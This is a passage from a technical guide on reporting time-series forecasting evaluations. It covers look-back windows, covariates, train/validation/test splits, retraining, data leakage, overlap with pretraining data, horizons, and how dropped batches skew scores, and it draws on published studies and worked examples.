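With ten-minute steps, a 96-step look-back covers only 16 hours, so a model that can only repeat yesterday's pattern cannot work. Calendar covariates may also have helped so much on Solar, which has ten-minute steps, because they gave the models the time of day, which a 16-hour window shows only indirectly. If so, they would help less with a longer look-back.

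A fixed look-back length is reasonable when the application has no more history, or when the study compares how well models use a short history. It is hardest to defend when it applies only to the competing models. Abdelmalak and colleagues cite the IRPA method, which was tried with look-backs of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps while all the other models were kept at 96. Tuning the length for every model takes more computing time, and the extra tuning has to be equal across models.

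### Covariates the forecaster would have

Covariates differ in what a forecaster knows about them at the forecast origin. A town's electricity supplier knows whether next Tuesday is a holiday. It doesn't know that day's temperature, but it can obtain a weather forecast. For some variables, such as the load in a neighbouring town, it may have only past values. A model that takes measured temperatures from the forecast period as input uses information from after the origin.

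Kaljevic and colleagues tested how much this matters for forecasts of electricity load one day ahead. They supplied the future covariates exactly, or with random noise, or not at all. They measured the noise in multiples of the typical error that a simple statistical model made when forecasting the covariate. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for TimesNet and for Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model that they trained further on each dataset:

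| | No future covariates | Exact | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 1 | Noise × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England, TimesNet | 4.02 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 5.17 |
| New England, Chronos-2 | 3.23 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.46 | 7.29 |
| California, TimesNet | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| California, Chronos-2 | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.75 |

Exact covariates roughly halved both models' errors in New England. Chronos-2 was more accurate than TimesNet with exact values, but less accurate once the noise in the covariates reached the size of a typical error. In California, Chronos-2 did slightly worse with noise of that size than with no future covariates.

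One covariate in the New England data is the grid operator's own load forecast, which Kaljevic and colleagues exempted from their noise procedure and which probably accounts for much of the gain. The noise was also independent from hour to hour, whereas a real weather forecast is often too warm or too cold all day, so errors in real forecasts could reduce accuracy more or less than the test suggests.

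A model without external covariate forecasts can produce its own, but this is risky. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three real tasks in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*. The pretrained models first forecast the covariates, then treated the median forecasts as known values. This worked worse than forecasting all the series together, and the models' uncertainty ranges contained the true value less often. Passing on the uncertainty of the covariate forecasts recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

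A model that accepts covariates may still fail to use them. In an artificial test, Choi and colleagues made the target an exact copy of a covariate from 8 or 16 steps earlier and asked models to forecast the next 8 steps, so the input already contained the correct values. A simple linear method forecast them almost perfectly. Chronos-2 benefited strongly from the covariate, but four other pretrained models did about as well as they did without it. The result for Chronos-2 may not generalise. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 failed to use a covariate that led a random walk, although it forecast the walk nearly perfectly when given the covariate's future values.

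Covariates can greatly increase forecast error when the look-back is short. When Moretti and colleagues gave Chronos-2 covariates on ETTm1, its squared error rose from 0.919 to 5.667 with a look-back of 96 steps, but fell from 0.342 to 0.314 with a look-back of 720. A paper that mentions the covariates but not the look-back could therefore be describing either result.

### Wording for inputs and model form

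The forecasting model card has no field for which variables the authors scored. For a single target, a sufficient statement might be:

"We forecast and score only the town's hourly demand. The model receives the last 336 hours of demand and of measured temperature. For the 24 hours ahead, it also receives the hour, the weekday and a holiday flag, which are known in advance, and the temperature forecast that the weather service issued at 18:00 on the day before. It never receives temperatures measured after the forecast origin. All baselines except exponential smoothing, which uses only past demand, receive the same inputs."

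For a collection such as Electricity, authors also need to describe what the series share:

"We treat the 321 customers in the data as separate series, and the model forecasts each customer from that customer's past alone. The model is a hybrid in which all customers share the network's weights and each also has 16 learned numbers of its own, so it cannot forecast a new customer without further training. We forecast all 321 customers and weight them equally in the score. For every model, including the baselines, we used the validation period to choose a look-back of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 hours, and we list the chosen lengths in the appendix. To test our new layer, we replaced it with a plain linear one and kept everything else the same."

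## Training, validation, retraining and pretraining data

The data used to train a model matter as much as the inputs to each forecast. A model fitted last night and one fitted a year ago can give different forecasts from the same 48 hours of demand. A model pretrained on thousands of datasets may even have learned from the values it has to forecast. For each scored forecast, readers need to be able to tell which data had been used to develop the model by then.

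### Fixed, expanding and sliding training periods

Suppose the town's supplier tests a model on each day from 10 to 19 February, with a new forecast every midnight. In *fixed-origin training*, the supplier fits the model once and uses it for every forecast. With an *expanding window*, the supplier refits the model before each forecast on all the data recorded so far. With a *sliding window*, the supplier refits it before each forecast on a fixed length of recent data, here the latest 35 days.

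| Forecast for | Fixed-origin | Expanding window | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 1 January to 4 February | 1 January to 9 February | 6 January to 9 February |
| 19 February | 1 January to 4 February | 1 January to 18 February | 15 January to 18 February |

An expanding window suits short series because it discards no data. A sliding window adapts faster after a change. If a large factory opened in the town on 1 February, the 35-day window would contain only post-opening data from 7 March onwards, while the expanding window would still include all of January.

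The term "rolling-origin evaluation" doesn't tell readers whether or how often a model was retrained. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA at every origin but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally. A table that compares the two may therefore compare a newly fitted model with one fitted months earlier. The phrase "rolling window" is also ambiguous, because some papers use it for a sliding training period and others for a look-back window that moves through the test period while the parameters stay frozen.

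### Why "70/10/20" does not identify a split

A ratio gives dates only if readers know which rows it divides. For ETTh1, those may be all 17,420 rows or, as in most papers, the first 14,400. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TSFLAB*, which describes a toolkit for AI agents that run forecasting experiments, use those 14,400 and give the split in rows: 8,640 for training, 2,880 for validation and 2,880 for testing. That is 60/20/20. Many papers split other datasets 70/10/20, and someone could apply either ratio to either version of the file:

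| Rule | Training rows | Last training day | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/20/20 of the first 14,400 | 8,640 | 25 June 2017 | 24 October 2017 to 20 February 2018 |
| 70/10/20 of the first 14,400 | 10,080 | 24 August 2017 | 24 October 2017 to 20 February 2018 |
| 60/20/20 of all 17,420 | 10,452 | 9 September 2017 | 1 February to 26 June 2018 |
| 70/10/20 of all 17,420 | 12,194 | 21 November 2017 | 1 February to 26 June 2018 |

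The upper two rules test on the same hours, but Shen and colleagues warn that results under the two are not comparable. The 70/10/20 split gives the model 17 per cent more training data, and that data ends two months closer to the test period. The split ratio also changes the units of the score, because most papers on these datasets standardise with the training mean and standard deviation. A training standard deviation that is 2 per cent smaller raises every standardised squared error by 4 per cent, even if the forecasts are identical.

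The training dates matter a lot for this dataset because the whole test period is colder than the usual training period. The transformer's oil temperature averages 17.13 in the usual training rows, with a standard deviation of 9.18, and 4.85 in the test rows, with a standard deviation of 3.15. A model also trained on the previous autumn therefore has an advantage.

Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that "the standard protocol" doesn't tell a newcomer enough. They asked AI coding agents to reproduce four recent papers, with three attempts at each. When the agents weren't given the toolkit's written guide to forecasting conventions, nine of the 12 attempts failed review, and all nine used the wrong ETTh1 boundaries. The agents wrote their own data-loading code, as a human newcomer might.

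Experienced authors can depart from the convention too. Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, describe their 60:20:20 split of the ETT data as standard. But one of the methods they tested retrained 32 times on ETTh1, with at least 100 hours between retrainings. That requires at least 3,100 hours, and the usual test period has only 2,880, so they probably split the whole file. This would also help to explain why the linear model DLinear scored 0.457 in their test without retraining, when Saqur and colleagues list scores of 0.375 to 0.397 for it at the same horizon. Reporting the first and last dates of the test period would have made the split clear.

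### What validation data are for

Researchers choose settings on the validation period so that the test data play no part in the choice. In an invented example, the supplier tries three look-back lengths and gets these average errors in megawatts:

| Look-back | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 96 hours | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 168 hours | 4.0 | 4.1 |

A team that chooses by validation error picks 96 hours and reports a test error of 4.4, while a team that chooses by test error picks 168 hours and reports 4.1, which is 7 per cent lower. Both teams have the same three models, and nobody could have known on 9 February that 168 hours would do best. The advantage tends to grow with the number of settings tried, so a new model that its inventors adjusted fifty times on the test period can beat a better one that they ran once.

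Readers can't detect tuning on test data from the final numbers. When Shen and colleagues removed the part of their toolkit that runs training and evaluation, only five of 12 reproductions passed review, and the errors included tuning on test scores. The reviewers found these errors by reading the code. Tuning on test data is less obvious when it happens during training. A neural network passes through the training data many times, and a team that saves the model after each pass can report results from the pass with the lowest test error. The paper may still describe a validation period that the code never used to choose the model.

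The validation data also have to resemble the forecasting task. *EasyResearch* compares two ways of choosing a model on 15 real series, holding out the last 30 per cent of each series as test data. With shuffled cross-validation, the estimated errors were 19 per cent lower than the chosen models' errors on the test data. The other method compared models at rolling origins, then scored the best one on a separate final period within the first 70 per cent. On average, that score was within 1.5 per cent of the test error, and the models chosen this way had 14 per cent lower test error than those chosen by shuffled cross-validation.

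These averages come from only 15 series, and the difference in bias between the two methods was not statistically significant. On any single series, the unshuffled estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.46, almost as much as the shuffled one (1.48). Proper validation removes the bias in the model's favor, but a short test period still gives a noisy score.

The clearest result came from five artificial random walks. Each step in these series is pure chance, so no method can systematically beat repeating the last value. Shuffled cross-validation selected a machine-learning model for all five series, and each model did worse on future data than the last-value forecast. The rolling-origin comparison selected the last-value forecast for four of the five.

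Authors also rarely say what they did with the validation data after tuning. Once the supplier has chosen a look-back of 96 hours, it can keep the model trained up to 4 February or refit it on all 960 hours up to 9 February. For ETTh1 under the usual split, refitting adds a third more training data and removes the 120-day gap between the last training value and the first test value.

Many teams use the validation error to decide when to stop training a neural network, but refitting on the training and validation data together leaves no unused data for that decision. Teams that refit therefore have to fix the number of training passes in advance, and that number may not suit the larger dataset. Refitting and not refitting are both legitimate, but a refitted model has an advantage, so all models in a comparison need the same treatment.

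### Retraining during the test

To reproduce a test with retraining, another team needs to know how often the authors retrained, on which data, and whether they chose the settings again each time. The SARIMA demonstration on the CESNET data showed how easily a change in retraining frequency can be confounded with other changes. Recent studies have varied only the retraining frequency.

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten global models on two retail datasets. It used 28,298 series of daily Walmart product sales from M5, and VN1's weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Each test lasted a year, with a new forecast every day or week. Retraining ranged from weekly to never, the training window expanded, and the settings stayed the same throughout.

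Retraining less often hardly changed the accuracy of the point forecasts. Most models stayed within 5 per cent of the weekly-retraining result even if they were never retrained during the year, and on VN1 some less frequent schedules did significantly better. Forecasts of the range of likely sales were more sensitive to retraining frequency, and on M5 they got steadily worse as retraining became rarer, though by no more than 5 to 6 per cent.

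Computing time fell by almost half when retraining went from weekly to fortnightly, by about 75 per cent with monthly retraining, and by about 90 per cent with none. These savings roughly match the drop in the number of fits per year, from 52 with weekly retraining to 26 with fortnightly and 13 with four-weekly retraining. Without retraining, the saving can't reach the 98 per cent implied by one fit instead of 52, because making the forecasts also takes time. For a retailer the size of Walmart, Zanotti puts the average cost of daily-data forecasts at about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none.

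These results hold for stable demand, as Zanotti acknowledges. The selection of series may also have contributed to the results, because the experiment required two years of history for M5 and so excluded 2,192 series, presumably many of them newer products whose sales change the most. A second paper, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), found that retraining less often also made successive forecasts for the same date change less, which matters to a shop that has already ordered stock based on an earlier forecast.

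Kwak and colleagues found larger gains from retraining on eight of the usual benchmark datasets. They compared a model that they never retrained, one retrained at a fixed interval, and one retrained when a small neural network predicted from recent errors that accuracy was about to get worse. Some of the results for DLinear, with the average number of retrainings in brackets, were:

| Mean squared error | Never | Fixed interval | Triggered by errors |
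|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.457 | 0.451 (16) | 0.450 (17) |
| ETTm2 | 0.176 | 0.160 (35) | 0.160 (22) |
| Electricity | 0.196 | 0.196 (25) | 0.196 (32) |
| Exchange | 0.089 | 0.079 (7) | 0.078 (23) |
| Weather | 0.191 | 0.183 (18) | 0.182 (14) |

Retraining at a fixed interval lowered DLinear's error on all eight datasets, by between 0.3 and 12 per cent. But part of this gain may come from a gap between the training and test data, rather than from parameters ageing during the test. Kwak and colleagues used the validation data to tune the retraining methods and train the small network, but did not refit DLinear on them. If they split the whole ETTh1 file, the never-retrained model's training data ended about 145 days before the test began, and the first retraining closed much of that gap. The never-retrained model's error might have been lower if they had refitted every model just before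 the test.

The studies also retrained on different portions of the history. Zanotti refitted on the full history, while Kwak and colleagues started from the current parameters and trained further on the latest 1,000 steps. Those steps cover 1,000 days of exchange rates but about a week of the ten-minute Weather data, so papers that give a retraining window in steps should also state the length of a step.

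Retraining can also include choosing the model again. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) distinguishes refitting a model's parameters from reselecting its form, such as deciding whether exponential smoothing needs a seasonal component. On 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition, forecasts were about as accurate when the form was reselected on a fixed schedule that took little computation as when it was reselected at every opportunity, because the choice of form made little difference on average.

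Katz also tested a classic warning signal, which starts a new search when the model's recent errors look wrong. It matched full updating at a horizon of three months, but did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches, nine per series. A more elaborate trigger beat its matching fixed schedule by 0.4 per cent at a horizon of 18 months.

Anyone who proposes a retraining trigger should make the same check. On the Exchange data, Kwak and colleagues' trigger retrained the model 23 times and their fixed schedule retrained it seven times, so the small difference in error could come from more retraining rather than better timing.

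### Forms of leakage

Scaling, gap filling and covariates can all leak future information, as earlier sections described. Leakage can also come from how researchers decompose series, build training examples and combine series.

Decomposition is a common source of leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues used empirical mode decomposition to split a random walk into fast and slow components, then forecast the components with a tree-based method and ARIMA. They tested from 50 origins, each with a horizon of 20 steps. The root mean squared error was 3.12 when they decomposed the whole series before splitting it into training and test data, and 5.65 when they decomposed only the data available at each origin. Repeating the last value gave 3.46, which no method can reliably beat on a random walk without leakage. Decomposing the whole series had put information about its future into the slow components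 used for training. Forecasters can check for this kind of error by testing a method on simulated random walks. If it clearly beats repeating the last value, its code probably leaks.

Test data can leak into training if researchers cut a series into frames before they split it. The town's 72-hour frames start one hour apart. If the supplier cuts all the frames first, then assigns the early ones to training and the late ones to testing, the last training frame and the first test frame share 23 of their 24 target hours. The model has then trained on nearly all the values it has to forecast in the first test frame. To avoid this, the supplier has to split the hours first or leave out the frames near the boundary. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) compares leaky and clean versions of this step for LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The effect was largest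 with tenfold cross-validation, where leakage improved the root mean squared error by up to 20.5 per cent.

Retraining can also leak future data. At midnight, a frame whose 24 target hours began at noon is only half complete. The supplier can retrain only on frames whose last target hour has passed, and can judge a forecast only once its whole horizon has passed. Kwak and colleagues follow this rule, since their trigger uses only errors from completed forecasts. With a horizon of 720 hours, the targets of the newest usable frame began 30 days earlier.

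A global model can also learn about one series' test period from another series' training data. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the series in the M3 and M4 competitions were not aligned in time, so one series' training period can include a recession that falls in another's test period.

Finally, a value time-stamped before the forecast origin may not have been available at the origin. The same paper gives the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so people who work from nine to five get the forecast on the day it describes.

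### A test that alters the future

Reading code for all these faults is slow. The automated test in *EasyResearch*, which alters every value after the origin, can find many of them at once. A team could apply it to the town's model like this:

1. Choose an origin, such as midnight at the end of 9 February, run the whole procedure from raw data to forecast, and save the result.
2. Change every later value, for instance by adding 1,000 megawatts to all 240 hours from 10 to 19 February.
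3. Run the whole procedure again with the same random seed.
4. Compare the two forecasts. Any difference beyond rounding means that the future has reached the model.

If the team had standardised the whole series at once, step 2 would raise the mean by 200 megawatts, and the forecast would change. The test has to include data preparation, where many leaks occur, and cover several origins, because a fault such as backward filling only shows next to a gap. A short training run is usually enough, since a leak can change the output even if the model isn't well trained.

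The test has blind spots:

| Route | Example | Does the test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation fitted on the whole series | scaling, decomposition | yes |
| Training examples that reach past the origin | frames cut before the split | yes |
| Covariates measured after the origin | tomorrow's actual temperature | yes, if the test alters covariates too |
| Future values in another series | unaligned economic series | yes, if the test alters every series after the same date |
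| Values published late | today's average, used at noon | no |
| Settings chosen on test scores | the look-back length with the lowest test error | only if the run repeats the choice |
| Data used in pretraining | a model that has already trained on the test series | no |

### When one model's training set is another's test set

A user may apply a pretrained model without fitting it to any data, in which case its training data is whatever its makers collected. Makers often advertise *zero-shot* forecasts, meaning forecasts of series on which the model has never trained. Whether a forecast is zero-shot depends on the model as well as the dataset. Suppose the makers of model A pretrain it on the Electricity data and test it on Solar, and the makers of model B do the reverse. Both papers can accurately call their results zero-shot. But if a third team compares A and B on Electricity, only B's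 forecasts are zero-shot, because A has already trained on the test data.

In *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data used for 22 pretrained models. They found no sign that any team had tested its model on its own training data, but each team had divided the public datasets differently between training and testing. Only 6 per cent of the datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any model, and Meyer and colleagues consider only those suitable for a genuine zero-shot comparison.

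Dataset names do not reliably show whether datasets overlap. The customer data from ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014 appear as "Electricity" in some collections and "ECL" in another, and "Elecdemand" is the "Australian Electricity Demand" data divided by 1,000. Datasets that seem to match can also differ. Two collections contain car-ride data from 2015 and cite the same source, but one holds Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

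Overlap is harder still to detect in solar power data. The pretraining data for the Chronos models include solar output from all US states, at five-minute and hourly steps. The GIFT-Eval benchmark tests on Alabama alone, at steps from ten minutes to a week, and took its copy from a different repository. A third collection has Alabama at ten-minute and weekly steps, and two other models were trained on that version. A value-by-value comparison would not match five-minute readings with ten-minute ones, even though they describe the same power plants on the same days. TiRex's developers noticed the shared name, couldn't establish whether the data were identical, and left the dataset out as a precaution.

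Two datasets can also share information without sharing any values. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as the German DAX, and used them to forecast the US S&P 500 in 2020. The S&P 500 was in neither training set. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019. In the other they ran to the end of 2020, so they included the crash in other countries' markets at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

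Up to 1 May 2020, the average absolute error was 190 index points with the overlap and 217 without it. After that date, the errors were almost equal (108.7 and 108.3). The overlapping data helped in eight of ten runs with different random seeds, with results ranging from 5 per cent worse to 37 per cent better. This is a modest effect from one small model, in an example chosen around an exceptional event, and Meyer and colleagues say that nobody knows the size of the effect in real pretrained models.

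The effect of training on data from the test period can be much larger when the series are closely related. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. The error for the metro fell 43 per cent, from 439 to 248, when the training data for buses, trains and roads extended through the metro's test period.

Meyer and colleagues derive two requirements from these findings. Model makers should be free to pretrain on any data, because outsiders can hardly check which data they used. The test should contain only values recorded after the latest time stamp in any compared model's training data. If model A's data end in December 2024 and model B's in March 2026, both must forecast values from April 2026 onwards.

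Meyer and colleagues reject the simpler rule of a single cut-off date for all training data because it would keep recent patterns out of new models. But under their own rule, the test period moves each time someone adds a newer model, and the older models have to be run again. The rule also relies on developers to publish the last date in their data. If they don't, the release date of the weights (the model's parameters) is a safe substitute, because the weights can't contain information from after their release.

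### Fresh, flagged and live test data

Few benchmarks meet both requirements yet, but several partial remedies exist. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had never or rarely used. They collected the datasets from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and competitions, then defined 98 forecasting tasks and tested 12 pretrained models. They describe the evaluation as free from data leakage, which is a little too strong. Datasets that are new to benchmarks may still appear in pretraining collections. Even if they don't, a dataset from 2020 reflects the pandemic, and so may other series from that period in the pretraining data.

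Fresh data also protects against leakage only temporarily. Shchur and colleagues observe that nothing prevents developers from training future models on TIME. They expect little from automatic detection, since determining whether a model was trained on a given series remains an open research problem. For their own benchmark, they ask contributors to declare any overlap and then use a substitute score for the affected tasks. Dropping those tasks for every model would keep the scores comparable, but the benchmark would shrink with each submission that had new overlap.

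GIFT-Eval's public ranking flags models for test-data leakage. Each model's settings file has a leakage field set to "Yes" or "No", and the table lists all the "No" models first, sorting by accuracy within each group. One of the Chronos models has a "Yes", and DLinear has a "No". The code for the flag appears in *ADD tempo ensemble*, a change proposed by the user idevede that would have deleted it (apparently by accident, from an older copy) and left the models ranked by accuracy alone.

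This is a large improvement on a single unsorted list, but one flag covers all 97 of a model's results, so a model trained on one small test dataset gets the same "Yes" as a model trained on every one of them. A "No" is also only as reliable as the maker's knowledge of its own data, and the Solar case shows how hard that is to establish.

Another way to avoid leakage is to pretrain only on computer-generated series, as was done for ForecastPFN, a 2023 model on the list of Meyer and colleagues. Such a model can't have memorised a real dataset, and no real event can leak through a related series. But if the developers adjust the generator until the model scores well on GIFT-Eval, they have indirectly tuned on the test data. Authors who use this method should therefore say which real data, if any, guided the design of the generator.

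Live evaluation offers the strongest guarantee against leakage, because nobody can train on values that don't exist yet. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform where participants must submit their forecasts before the true values occur. By the time of the paper, the platform had run more than 5,000 rounds on 186 energy series. The paper calls this the only approach that prevents leakage in pretrained models. Others have since adopted it. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes a benchmark that collects new values from public data streams in several domains and admits only forecasts of the real future. Shen and colleagues' project also runs a public ranking with live tracks.

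Live tests take months to produce results, according to Shchur and colleagues. Models that join at different dates also face different periods, so a model that joined just before a calm spring will look better than one that joined before a stormy winter. *LiveHouse-TS* names fair comparison across joining dates as one of its design goals. The guarantee against leakage applies only to the live scores. TS-Arena publishes a quarterly archive of past rounds for offline testing, and anyone can train a later model on that archive.

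### Wording for training, validation and pretraining

For the town's own model, a sufficient description might be:

"We trained on 1 January to 4 February 2024 (840 hours) and used 5 to 9 February (120 hours) to choose the look-back length and the number of training passes. We then refitted the model on all 960 hours with those settings. The test targets are the 240 hours from 10 to 19 February. At each midnight during the test, we refitted the parameters from scratch on all data since 1 January, with the same settings. We treated every baseline the same way. We fixed all settings before computing any test scores. When we altered all demand and covariate values after each of the ten origins, the forecasts from that origin did not change."

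With a pretrained model, authors also have to account for data that they didn't choose. With invented names and dates, they could write:

"We used version 2.1 of model A, released on 3 March 2026, and version 1.0 of model B, released on 20 March 2026, without further training. The makers of A list their pretraining data, which include the Electricity dataset but no other electricity demand data. The makers of B do not publish a list. Our test period runs from 1 April to 30 September 2026, after the release of both models. We also report scores for 2025 in the appendix and mark those for B as possibly affected by overlap with its pretraining data."

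## Forecast horizon and the forecasts that are scored

Two teams can train identical models and still report different errors if one forecasts further ahead or scores a different set of forecasts. Papers usually state the horizon as a number of steps but rarely report how many forecasts the score covers.

### What "24 hours ahead" can mean

The *lead time* of a forecast value is its distance from the forecast origin, and the horizon is the longest lead time. A forecast with a horizon of 24 hours therefore has 24 lead times, and a model usually does worse at the later ones. If $e_{t,h}$ is the error of the forecast made at origin t for h steps ahead, and there are N origins, then papers use three different averages:

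$$
E_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} e_{t,h}^2, \qquad
\bar{E}_H = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_h, \qquad
\frac{1}{4}\left(\bar{E}_{96}+\bar{E}_{192}+\bar{E}_{336}+\bar{E}_{720}\right)
$$

A reported forecast error may be the error at a single lead time, the average error over all lead times up to the horizon, or the average error over the four horizons that most papers on long-range forecasting use.

For simplicity, suppose that the town's demand were a random walk whose hourly changes have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and that the supplier always forecast the last known value. The mean squared error at lead time h would be h, so the root mean squared error at 24 hours ahead would be √24 = 4.9 megawatts. The mean squared error averaged over lead times 1 to 24 would be 12.5, and its square root would be 3.5 megawatts. Either number could appear in a paper as the "24-hour-ahead error", although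 the second is 28 per cent lower.

Averaging over four horizons gives more weight to short lead times than to long ones. Lead times 1 to 96 enter all four terms, while lead times 337 to 720 enter only the last. The first 96, which are four days of hourly data, therefore carry 48 per cent of the weight in a "long-term" score. The final 384 carry 13 per cent, although they make up more than half of the longest forecast.

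### The delay before the first forecast value

So far the first forecast value has come directly after the origin, but in practice there is often a gap. If the town's supplier has to order electricity at noon for the whole next day, its last observed value covers 11:00 to noon, and its first forecast covers midnight to 01:00. It still forecasts 24 values, but their lead times run from 13 to 36 hours.

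In the random-walk example, the average squared error over those lead times is 24.5 instead of 12.5, so the root mean squared error rises from 3.5 to 4.9 megawatts. A paper that tests the model from midnight, with no gap, would understate the supplier's error by more than a quarter. Late data also increase the error, because meter readings that arrive six hours late add six hours to every lead time.

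### One-shot and recursive forecasts

A *one-shot* (direct) model outputs all 24 values at once. A *recursive* model forecasts one step or a short block, adds that forecast to its look-back window as if it were data, and repeats until it reaches the horizon.

Recursive forecasts can accumulate errors. Suppose demand is 10 megawatts above its usual level and that, on average, 90 per cent of any such excess remains an hour later. A model that has learned 95 per cent forecasts an excess of 9.5 megawatts for the next hour instead of 9. When the model is applied repeatedly, the error grows to 2.6 megawatts after 13 hours, then shrinks as both the forecast and the expected demand return to the usual level.

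According to *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, almost all the long-range models it surveys are one-shot, which avoids this accumulation. But a one-shot model is built for a particular horizon. A plain linear model with a look-back of 720 steps, for example, has 69,216 parameters for a horizon of 96 and 519,120 for a horizon of 720. When a results table has four rows, one for each horizon, they therefore usually come from four separately trained models, whose forecasts for the next hour can differ.

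*To See Far, Look Close* (2026) reports that models trained on short horizons and then extended recursively beat models trained directly for long ones, so one-shot forecasting isn't always more accurate. Authors who use a recursive model should give the number of steps it predicts at a time as well as the horizon, because a 96-step forecast made 24 steps at a time reuses its own output three times, and one made a single step at a time does so 95 times.

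### Three winners from four horizons

Brigato and colleagues tested how much the choice of horizons affects a ranking. They took six datasets (the four ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange) and four models from their larger study, and averaged the mean squared error over three of the usual horizons, leaving out a different one each time. The first row below includes every horizon and gives the average of their published scores for the six datasets.

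| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.422 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.386 | TimeXer, by 0.0004 |
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

Three different models come first depending on which horizons are averaged, and DLinear goes from clearly last to clearly first when the 336-step horizon is dropped. Working backwards from the averages, DLinear's error was about 0.23 at 96 steps, 0.30 at 192, 0.68 at 336 and 0.47 at 720. It is strange for a model to do much worse at 336 steps than at 720, and the other three models all did better at the shorter of these horizons. DLinear may have trained badly on one dataset at 336 steps, or its scores for 336 and 720 steps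 may have been swapped. If they were swapped, PatchTST would take DLinear's first place, and three different models would still come first.

The other wins are too small to mean much. TimeXer leads by 0.002 and 0.001 in its two rows. On Exchange alone, its best training runs had an error 0.031 below its average, enough to lower the six-dataset average by 0.005. These results suggest that TimeXer, PatchTST and iTransformer perform about equally on these datasets, and that an author could make any of several models rank first by omitting a horizon.

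Some authors omit horizons, usually for ordinary reasons. Brigato and colleagues point out that the benchmark BasicTS+ evaluates long-range forecasting only at 336 steps. Another benchmark reports all four horizons but analyzes which models suit which data using only the 96-step results. As with datasets, a paper should name any horizon its authors tested but did not report.

### Counting the test windows

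The *stride* is the number of steps by which the origin moves from one test window to the next. For a test period of T target values, a horizon of H and a stride of s, the number of windows is

$$
N = \left\lfloor \frac{T-H}{s} \right\rfloor + 1
$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The usual test period of ETTh2 has 2,880 hours. At a horizon of 336 hours (two weeks), a stride of one hour gives 2,545 windows, a stride of a day gives 107, and a stride of two weeks gives eight.

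As with the town's training frames, neighbouring windows share almost all their hours, here 335 of 336 target hours, and only eight windows fit without overlapping. But scoring only those eight covers 2,688 hours and leaves the last eight days unscored. And a stride of 24 hours ties each lead time to a time of day. If every forecast starts at midnight, the error 18 hours ahead is always the error in the early evening, when demand peaks, and a reader can't tell whether the forecast is poor because of the long lead time or because evenings are hard to predict.

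As in the town's test, the formula assumes that the first look-back may reach into the validation period. TFB's *Source code for ts_benchmark.baselines.utils* calculates the number of forecasts as the number of rows minus the look-back, minus the horizon, plus one. With a look-back of 512 hours, this gives 2,545 forecasts if the rows passed to the code include the 512 hours before the test period, and 2,033 if they don't.

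The horizon also changes which forecast origins are scored. A 96-hour horizon gives 2,785 windows, and a 720-hour horizon gives 2,161, the last of which starts 30 days before the end of the data. Part of an increase in error from one horizon to the next can therefore come from the different weight on each part of the test period.

### The batch that disappears

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced TFB, a benchmark that tests statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning methods under the same procedure. They used ETTh2 to show how a single line of code can change which forecasts are scored. Testing software processes windows in batches to save time. If the batch size does not divide the number of windows exactly, the last batch is incomplete, and much of the code in this field discarded it.

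At a batch size of 32, the 2,545 windows fill 79 batches, with 17 windows left over. At a batch size of 512, they fill four batches, with 497 left over. The table gives the mean squared error of three models at each batch size when the incomplete last batch is discarded. A batch size of 1 discards nothing, so its row has the correct scores.

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
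|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

PatchTST's error falls by 17 per cent without any change in its forecasts. FEDformer, an older Transformer, is the best of the three at batch sizes 1 and 32, and PatchTST is the best at 64 and above.

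The errors fall this far because the discarded windows are always the latest ones, and in ETTh2 those were hard to forecast. From the scores, PatchTST's average error on the last 113 windows works out to about 1.40, nearly four times its average on the rest, while FEDformer's error on those 113 windows works out to about 0.84. Discarding them removes the part of the test where FEDformer had its biggest advantage. At a batch size of 512, the score includes no hour after the morning of 31 January 2018, so the test period ends almost three weeks early.

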